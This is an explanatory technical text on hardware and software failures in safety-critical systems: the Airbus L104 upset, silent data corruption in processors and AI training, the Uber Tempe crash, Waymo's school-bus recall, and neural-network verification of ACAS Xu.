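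The official documents do not explain how new software could make a computer more sensitive to particles. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its programmers had not protected the critical data with enough safeguards, such as keeping three copies. He is surprised that the upset occurred so soon after L104's release, because the FAA and EASA had long published guidance on particle strikes. His guess fits the official statements, but Airbus has not published the details needed to confirm it.

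Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, considered two other possibilities. L104 might have moved the elevators under a condition that L103+ did not use, so that one corrupted value could now have a large effect, or it might have come with different and more sensitive hardware. Airbus's instructions are evidence against the second possibility for at least some aircraft, because mechanics could load L103+ into the existing computers.

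Ladkin also doubted the usual view that neutrons cause most upsets at altitude. Writing from memory, he said the claim rested on one experiment in which a chip's bits flipped more often in one direction than the other. He would expect uncharged particles to flip them equally often both ways. The asymmetry is not a strong objection, because a neutron acts indirectly, by knocking charged fragments out of atoms in the chip, and a memory cell may lose charge more easily than it gains it. Northrop Grumman's tests also showed that neutrons can disrupt aircraft computers, but not that a neutron or a solar flare affected flight 1230.

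In a later message, Ladkin was most surprised that the developers had "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The modification documents describe L104 as part of the "Safety Beyond Standard" programme, so the update was apparently meant to make the aircraft safer. The A330's 1.2-second memory had also been an improvement, made to correct a problem found in testing.

### A random trigger and a systematic weakness

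Qantas 72 was both a random and a systematic failure. The air-data unit began to send spikes at an unpredictable time, and restarting it stopped them. Any A330 or A340 that received the same spikes with the same timing would have pitched down, and only a design change could prevent that. If Airbus's account is right, JetBlue 1230 was also both, since going back to the L103+ software removed the danger without protecting the aircraft from radiation.

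The rate of such accidents is the rate of the hardware disturbance multiplied by the probability that the software mishandles it. Engineers can use error-correcting memory to make harmful disturbances rarer, or improve the software so that it tolerates more of them. One of the three known episodes of air-data spikes led to a pitch-down. Airbus could lower that proportion by changing the software, even without knowing what had caused the spikes.

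The combination is easy to miss when different people analyse the two parts. Northrop Grumman's engineers estimated how often and in what ways an air-data unit would fail, and Airbus's analysts checked the flight computers against the failures they knew of. The hardware analysis did not include repeated spikes, so Airbus's analysts did not fully consider them. IEC 61508's measures against both kinds of failure would not have been enough if each group had relied on the other to identify this case.

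## Processors that give wrong answers without stopping

When a stray particle corrupts data in an aircraft computer, a restart normally clears the effect. A physical defect in a chip remains after a restart and can keep producing wrong results for months. Some of these errors crash the program. Others cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error and the program continues with the false value.

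Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor fault that made rows disappear from a database. The processor had returned 0 for a simple calculation, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*.

### How common defective chips are

Two large data-centre operators, Google and Meta, drew attention to the problem in 2021. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores (processing units on a chip) per several thousand machines. Meta had seen hundreds of cases and put the rate at about one device in a thousand. For bit flips caused by radiation, Meta (2025) reports one fault per million devices.

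Google's later measurements agree with the figure of one in a thousand. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that the makers' tests missed, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. The rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. These figures are lower limits, because Google's own tests also miss some defective chips.

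The defective processors gave a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every seven weeks. For defective AI accelerators, chips specialised for machine learning, the median was 916,000 during real training work.

If one chip in a thousand has a defect that makes it err at the median rate for processors, the average over all chips is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. This average is misleading because the defective chip errs every few weeks and the other 999 don't have the defect. A chip that has made one such error is therefore far more likely than the others to make the next, whereas knowing which chip a particle has struck is little help in predicting which will be struck next.

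These rates come from data centres and may not apply to cars. According to Computer Architecture Today, chip makers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial products and close to zero in automotive ones. The data-centre rates show that makers can miss such a target by a wide margin.

### A fault confined to one chip

A defective chip is like a chip with a design fault in that its errors have a permanent cause and recur with particular instructions and data. But other chips of the same model do not have the defect, so replacing the chip solves the problem.

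In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's training clusters. When multiplying matrices of single-precision numbers, two of the GPUs gave wrong results across the whole range of input values tested, and a third did so only in certain bands of values.

A defective processor's errors are less repeatable than those of a faulty program. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 suspect servers at Google and found 100 defective ones. Only one of these failed when tested with a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences, because the outcome depended on what the chip had just been doing and on its electrical state.

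A simulation by the same researchers shows how this can happen. They forced one signal in a processor to always indicate that a number was ready for use. A multiplication that started too early used a zero left in place of the number and gave a wrong result. An identical multiplication immediately afterwards gave the right result, even though the fault was still present, because the correct number had arrived by then.

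Zheng and colleagues reran the work that had revealed each GPU as faulty. Some GPUs gave wrong answers in every rerun, and others in as few as one in 100 million. A GPU that fails this rarely can appear to fail at random, as can a program that fails only on rare inputs.

The two companies explain the defects differently. Mitra and colleagues attribute them to manufacturing, including weak spots that pass the first tests and fail later. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to gradual wear from intensive use, because only 25% of their cases appeared in tests before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year. The explanations overlap, since a weak spot may need a year of heavy use to fail. IEC 61508's definition of a random hardware failure requires degradation, so it fits defects that appear through wear better than those present when the chip leaves the factory.

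### Corrupted training runs

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so even rare defects matter. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite six interruptions from such corruption in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines known to corrupt data. When they trained models from scratch, the loss, a measure of the model's error, looked nearly the same on both kinds of machine. But the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, drifted apart. This drift is not necessarily harmful. When the researchers trained an existing model further on question answering, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as those from the healthy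 machines.

In one case, the loss jumped near the end of training and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for the model trained on a working machine. The failed model would also give wrong answers on working hardware, so these are model errors, even though a defective chip caused them.

Such errors are hard to diagnose. ByteDance's engineers restarted one training run ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, at different points, while other runs finished normally. A software bug would usually have appeared at the same point each time.

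### What a flipped bit does to a number

The effect of a hardware error on a neural network depends largely on which bit it changes. A single-precision number has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, or mantissa. If E is the exponent field read as a whole number and m is the fraction, a positive number normally has the value

(1 + m) × 2^(E − 127).

For 0.5, m is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Inverting the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips do much less:

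| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for how changing an exponent bit affects a value. With the bits numbered from 0 at the bottom, changing bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. This holds as long as the result is an ordinary finite number. For the top bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸.

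Any number with a magnitude below 2, which includes most weights in a network, has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 usually makes the number enormous. If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a code for an undefined result that spreads to later calculations. The number 8 already has a 1 in that bit, so flipping it makes the value almost zero.

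### How often a flip changes the output

Researchers measure a network's sensitivity to bit errors by fault injection, in which they deliberately change bits and compare the results with those of a normal run. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three language models on 13 tasks. The bit was in either a weight or an activation, which is a number the network calculates on the way to its answer. The three models' average accuracy fell most on a programming task, from 42.4% to 37.4%.

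The models used 16-bit half-precision numbers, in which flipping the top exponent bit changes a value by a factor of 65,536. When Huang and colleagues flipped that bit in an activation while Microsoft's Phi model was reading a yes-or-no question, the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 63%. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they flipped any other bit. If all 16 bits are equally likely to flip, flips of the top exponent bit alone would lower accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, about the whole loss they measured for such faults in their main experiment.

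Networks that used integers recovered best from bit flips, because no flip can move an integer outside a small fixed range. Those that used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, recovered worst. Errors in the early and middle layers often faded before the output, while errors in the last three or four layers did more damage. On the programming tasks, a corrupted weight did more harm than a corrupted activation, because the model reused the weight for every word it generated.

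Experiments on other networks also show that the effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips and on the original value. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, found that flipping the same bit in an image classifier sharply reduced its accuracy for some original values and had almost no effect for others. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, altered the inputs of matrix calculations while a small language model was training. In their test of each bit position, only flips in exponent bits measurably worsened the model, and some produced NaN.

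Most of these experiments use isolated random bit flips, but a defective chip can repeat the same kind of error thousands of times. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a network would fail on a defective chip, though they do show which numbers most need protection.

### Remedies and their costs

A persistent defect stays in the chip, while a transient error affects one calculation and leaves no damage. Some remedies work against only one of them:

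| Remedy | Detects a transient error? | Detects a persistent defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Two cores in lockstep | Yes | Yes, if the two cores give different results |
| Repeating the work on one core | Yes | Only if the second result differs |
| Periodic self-test | No | Yes, if the test triggers it |
| Range check on activations | If a value leaves its normal range | If a value leaves its normal range |
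| Checksum on a matrix product | If it alters the product | If it alters the product |

In **lockstep**, two cores run the same program on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the system has to stop or switch to a backup. According to Mitra and colleagues, duplicating logic more than doubles the chip area and energy needed for the duplicated part. As with any pair of identical computers, comparing them can't reveal a design fault they share, or a model error.

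Running the work twice on the same core avoids the need for a second core, but takes about twice as long. Xia and colleagues do this for part of a language model's training, and assume that a transient fault will not affect both runs identically. A persistent defect may affect both runs identically, but Vavelidou and colleagues found that it often does not, because the chip's state has changed by the second run. In their tests, repeating instructions exposed 39% more defective servers than checking the final outputs of the same test programs. Repetition still misses a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time.

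In a self-test, the chip periodically runs stored test patterns with known correct responses. Mitra and colleagues cite one such method that increases chip area by 1% and power use by 1%, and reduces speed by 3%. A self-test cannot detect a transient error that has already passed, and a defective chip can do harm between tests. One of Meta's tools tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. At Google's median rate, a defective processor would give about one wrong output in that time. Meta therefore also runs very short tests alongside normal work, which cover the fleet in days.

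Tests also miss defects they don't trigger. At ByteDance, standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues instead replay the actual training work on two groups of machines and compare the results, which adds about 3% to the running time. This method had resolved 40 incidents before publication.

**Range checks.** Engineers record the normal range of a layer's activations, and the program flags or limits any value outside it. This would easily catch 1.7 × 10³⁸, but not a change from 0.5 to 0.75. It would also almost certainly miss the errors from one of ByteDance's defective GPUs, which averaged less than 0.001. Xia and colleagues combine a check on the size of activations with repeated calculation and a rescaling of the numbers used to update the weights, which together add 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. They repeat the calculations where errors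 barely change the size of later values but do lasting damage to training.

**Checksums.** Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. To check a product Y = AW, the program adds up the rows of A, multiplies the resulting single row by W, and compares the answer with the sum of the rows of Y. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then:

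1. The correct product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to (62, 72).
2. The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by W also gives (62, 72).
3. If an error turns the 22 into 23, the rows of Y add up to (62, 73), and the mismatch reveals it.

If A has 1,000 rows, the check needs a thousandth as many multiplications as the product. If A has one row, as it can when a language model generates text for a single user, the check needs as many multiplications as the product. In real programs, the check also has to allow for rounding, so it can miss very small errors.

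In experiments by Huang and colleagues, checksums on about 31% of the matrix work prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. Checksums did much worse on real defective machines, where Ma and colleagues found that they did not detect errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that this was because the faults lay outside the multiplication circuits. ByteDance's data support this explanation, since only 17% of its defective GPUs first showed an error in an ordinary matrix multiplication.

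A checksum also cannot detect a weight that changed in memory before the multiplication, because both sides of the comparison use the same wrong weight. Error-correcting memory can repair such a change if only one bit has flipped.

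## Driverless cars: the Tempe crash and the school-bus recall

A driverless car has to recognise other road users, predict where they will go and plan a path around them. Developers usually train at least the recognition on examples and combine it with hand-written rules. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found no broken hardware in the car. In autumn 2025 Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release.

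### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the main source on the accident, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

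The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. The software processed each object they detected as follows:

1. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane.
3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
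4. If that path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or direction.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, and could predict that they would cross the road only if it had continuously tracked them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian.

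| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
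| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it treated her as a new object with no movement history. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road like traffic, although she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far for that to work, and the software registered an emergency.

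Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

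If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

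### Model errors and design decisions

The changing labels were model errors if the classifier was a learned component. The NTSB's description does not cover how Uber built the classifier, but developers normally train such classifiers on examples.

The other weaknesses in the software were ordinary systematic faults that came from design decisions. Engineers chose to discard an object's past positions when its label changed, to assign no crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and to delay emergency braking.

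Uber had enough information to foresee the danger. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for this. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on the stretch of road where the crash happened, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but like Ariane 4's successful flights, those trips were weak evidence about a situation the software could not handle.

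The driving system reported no sensor or system failure, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. A chip could have corrupted data without triggering a failure report, but the system's design explains each step in the car's records without a hidden hardware defect.

The car also had less redundancy than an ordinary Volvo of the same model. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Still, a separately designed system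 with its own radar and camera would have been a form of design diversity.

That left the operator as the only backup. Even if she had reacted perfectly whenever she was watching the road, a hazard arising at a random moment would have had about a one in three chance of coming while she was looking down. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at monitoring an automated system as its failures become rarer. Multiplying the system's failure rate by an alert driver's failure rate would therefore underestimate the combined failure rate. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

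### Would a better classifier have prevented the death?

If the classifier had labelled the woman a pedestrian from first detection until impact, the software could have used her earlier positions to predict that she was crossing, which might have prevented the crash. A more accurate classifier that still made occasional mistakes might not have prevented it, because a single wrong label would have erased her earlier positions.

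The classifier could also have recognised a pedestrian correctly but too late for the car to stop. At 44.6 mph, the car was covering about 20 metres per second. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, during which the car would have travelled about 26 metres. It would then have needed another 16 metres to stop. The total of 42 metres would take just over two seconds to cover at the original speed, so if the classifier had recognised a pedestrian 1.5 seconds before the impact, the car could not have stopped in time within those limits.

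Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision either. By a rough calculation, if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and increased its braking at the permitted rate, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

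Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake hard even if this could only soften an impact. It left Volvo's emergency braking on as well. Uber then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. This version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. It is unclear from the simulation how much each change contributed, because the new version also classified her correctly.

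### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. These signals are flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a stopped bus. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated that the investigation covered 2,000 vehicles.

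*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

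Waymo announced a recall in December 2025. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 100% of them as defective, since they all ran the affected software. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour and of 12 citations, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. This count is not directly comparable with Austin's 19, because the school district counted incidents and Waymo counted citations it had linked to one behaviour.

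The filing describes an interaction between two parts of the software. One was meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses, and the other predicted what other road users intended to do. After a car stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software would determine that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to get out of the way while the bus was still displaying its stop signals.

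The feature for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour. It began to cause violations because a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how another part of the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the feature relied on those predictions. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. The Ariane 501 failure was similar, in that old code failed because a new rocket supplied it with larger numbers.

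Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the new version, avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also made other, unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

The public record does not establish whether the fault lay in the trained or the hand-written parts of the software. Waymo left the description of the cause blank on the recall form. If a trained network wrongly predicted that the bus was about to move, the failure began with a model error. If the prediction was reasonable but a programmer had ranked the two objectives wrongly, it was an ordinary design fault. Both errors could also have occurred. The filing's wording is not enough to tell. Developers often train networks to predict other drivers' intentions, and an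 order of priority sounds like a written rule, but a company can also train the part that chooses the car's actions.

### Violations after the update

Violations continued after Waymo updated the cars. School officials in Austin pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

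The car had stopped correctly, so the incident does not match the behaviour described in the recall filing. The immediate cause was a human assistant's wrong answer that the signals were off, although the NTSB had yet to determine the probable cause. Changing the software's priorities would not have helped if the software accepted that answer. The assistant, like the operator in Tempe, was supposed to compensate for the software's limitations.

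On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo's statement that its cars have received no citations since March.

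The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The affected software was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after the update. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two-thirds would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from five a month to two. A proper comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period. The later incidents show that the update did not remove every cause of such violations.

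### Repairing a part, a program and a learned component

Replacing a broken hardware component with a new one of the same type restores the system to its earlier condition, with roughly the same failure rate. A mechanic has to check that the new part works and is installed correctly, but the rest of the system has not changed.

Correcting a faulty line of code removes the fault from every copy of the program that gets the update. A correction can introduce a new fault, as Airbus's redesign of the A330's angle-of-attack procedure did. But programmers can compare the old and new versions line by line and trace which other parts of the program use the changed code's output. If they have a formal proof, they can check whether it still holds.

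A wrong answer from a neural network usually has no single line or parameter that developers could correct. They normally add examples of the situation to the training data and train the network again. Training adjusts many parameters together, and each parameter may affect the answers to many inputs. The new network may therefore get some inputs wrong that the old one got right. Its failure probability is

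P(new) = P(old) − P(corrected inputs) + P(newly wrong inputs),

where the last two terms are the probabilities that such inputs occur in use.

For example, suppose a network misjudges 100 of 10,000 equally common scenes. Retraining corrects 60 of these errors but introduces 20 new ones, so the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.6%. If most of the new errors involve stopped school buses, the network is better on average but worse in a situation where errors can kill. An overall safety record can also hide such a weakness. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief cited the fleet's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians while announcing the recall.

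Retraining therefore calls for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after every change to check that what worked before still works. When programmers do this for ordinary code, they normally treat any newly failed test as a sign of a fault to correct. Retraining a network, however, is likely to make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Developers have to decide how many new errors they will accept, and they need separate results for dangerous situations as well as an overall error rate.

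They also need to test the complete system. A new prediction network could be more accurate than the old one and still cause problems in another part that had worked well with the old predictions. Replaying recorded encounters with stopped school buses might have revealed the problem in Waymo's August release, whether the prediction method was learned from data or written by programmers. The recall filing does not mention whether Waymo ran such a test.

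Uber reported that removing the braking delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Its result therefore does not show that the change would have been harmless at the higher speed.

A company can also keep its cars out of situations they handle badly. In Pai's formula for failure probability, such a restriction makes the inputs that the component gets wrong less likely to occur, whereas retraining changes which inputs it gets wrong. A restriction can work before anyone knows the cause, and whether the component was learned or written by programmers. After its cars made errors around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways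 nine days later. In 2025, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to accept a similar restriction by not operating while students were travelling to and from school.

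## ACAS Xu: proofs about a neural network, and guards around one

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of a nearby aircraft to recommend whether and how sharply to turn. Researchers compressed its large table of scores into small neural networks, which became a standard test case for proofs about learned components. Useful proofs are much harder to produce for networks that process camera images. Engineers can instead add a simple verified program that overrides such a network when it makes a dangerous mistake.

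### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems whose developers used an optimisation method to generate the advice instead of writing it by hand. The method looks for advice with a low risk of collision and few unnecessary alerts, and the developers stored the results in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table was more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware.

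The table's inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each situation, the system scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The option with the lowest score is best.

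Researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce these scores, one for each combination of previous advice and a selected time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the five remaining inputs and has 300 hidden neurons. All 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even 100 values for each of five inputs make 10 billion combinations. A network also produces outputs for inputs between tested points, and these outputs could be wrong.

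Two features make the networks suitable for proof. First, their inputs have a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe "a nearby intruder straight ahead" as a range for each of the five numbers. Second, the table serves as a specification because it contains the answers the networks should reproduce, although it does not specify the answers between its entries and may contain mistakes.

### How network verification works

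Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results, usually along with a constant. In the ACAS Xu networks, it then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(−x)
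- output y = a + b

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries ranges through the network:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. y = a + b therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This result is correct but too loose to prove the property. The output can reach 2 only if a and b are both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval propagation does not track that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, this looseness can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

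Splitting each neuron into its on and off states restores the connection:

| a | b | Possible x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, so 0 to 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x, so 0 to 1 |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 |

The output therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property. If every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. But the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

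Current tools need fewer splits because they use better bounds. They can bound a neuron by straight lines that depend on the input instead of by two fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, the exact answer, without any splitting. In larger networks such bounds are usually still too loose, so the tools use branch and bound, which splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. They drop a part as soon as its bounds prove the property there.

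Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast for any NP-complete problem.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex searched for an input that would violate a property, and at first allowed a neuron's stored values to break the ReLU rule. It then repaired these values one at a time, and considered a neuron's on and off cases separately only if five repairs had failed to settle it. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons in this way, the tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

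Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each proved for all 42 networks tested |
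| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network chooses a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never chooses a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left, the network chooses that again or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

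The two false properties had different explanations. The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The researchers later judged this acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The last property in the table exposed a real model error, an input for which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

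Proving the first property took more than two and a half hours per network on average, and proving another property of a single network took about 50 hours.

### What verification tools can do now

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A tool gets 10 points for proving a true property or finding a valid counterexample to a false one, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools.

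The ACAS Xu problems are no longer difficult for the best tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 of them, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and many proofs took only a few seconds. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017.

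The winner's results on other networks in 2026 were more mixed:

| Network | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO, which finds objects in images | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers, which classify images | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof about it will be. VGG-16 is more than a thousand times as large as either vision transformer, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. A proof becomes harder when more inputs can vary, when they can vary further, or when the network uses functions more complicated than ReLU.

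Two of the traffic-sign networks correctly classified over 95% of German test signs, and the third 82%. But in 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a change within the permitted range that altered the network's answer. High accuracy on ordinary test images therefore does not imply that a network's answers are stable under such changes.

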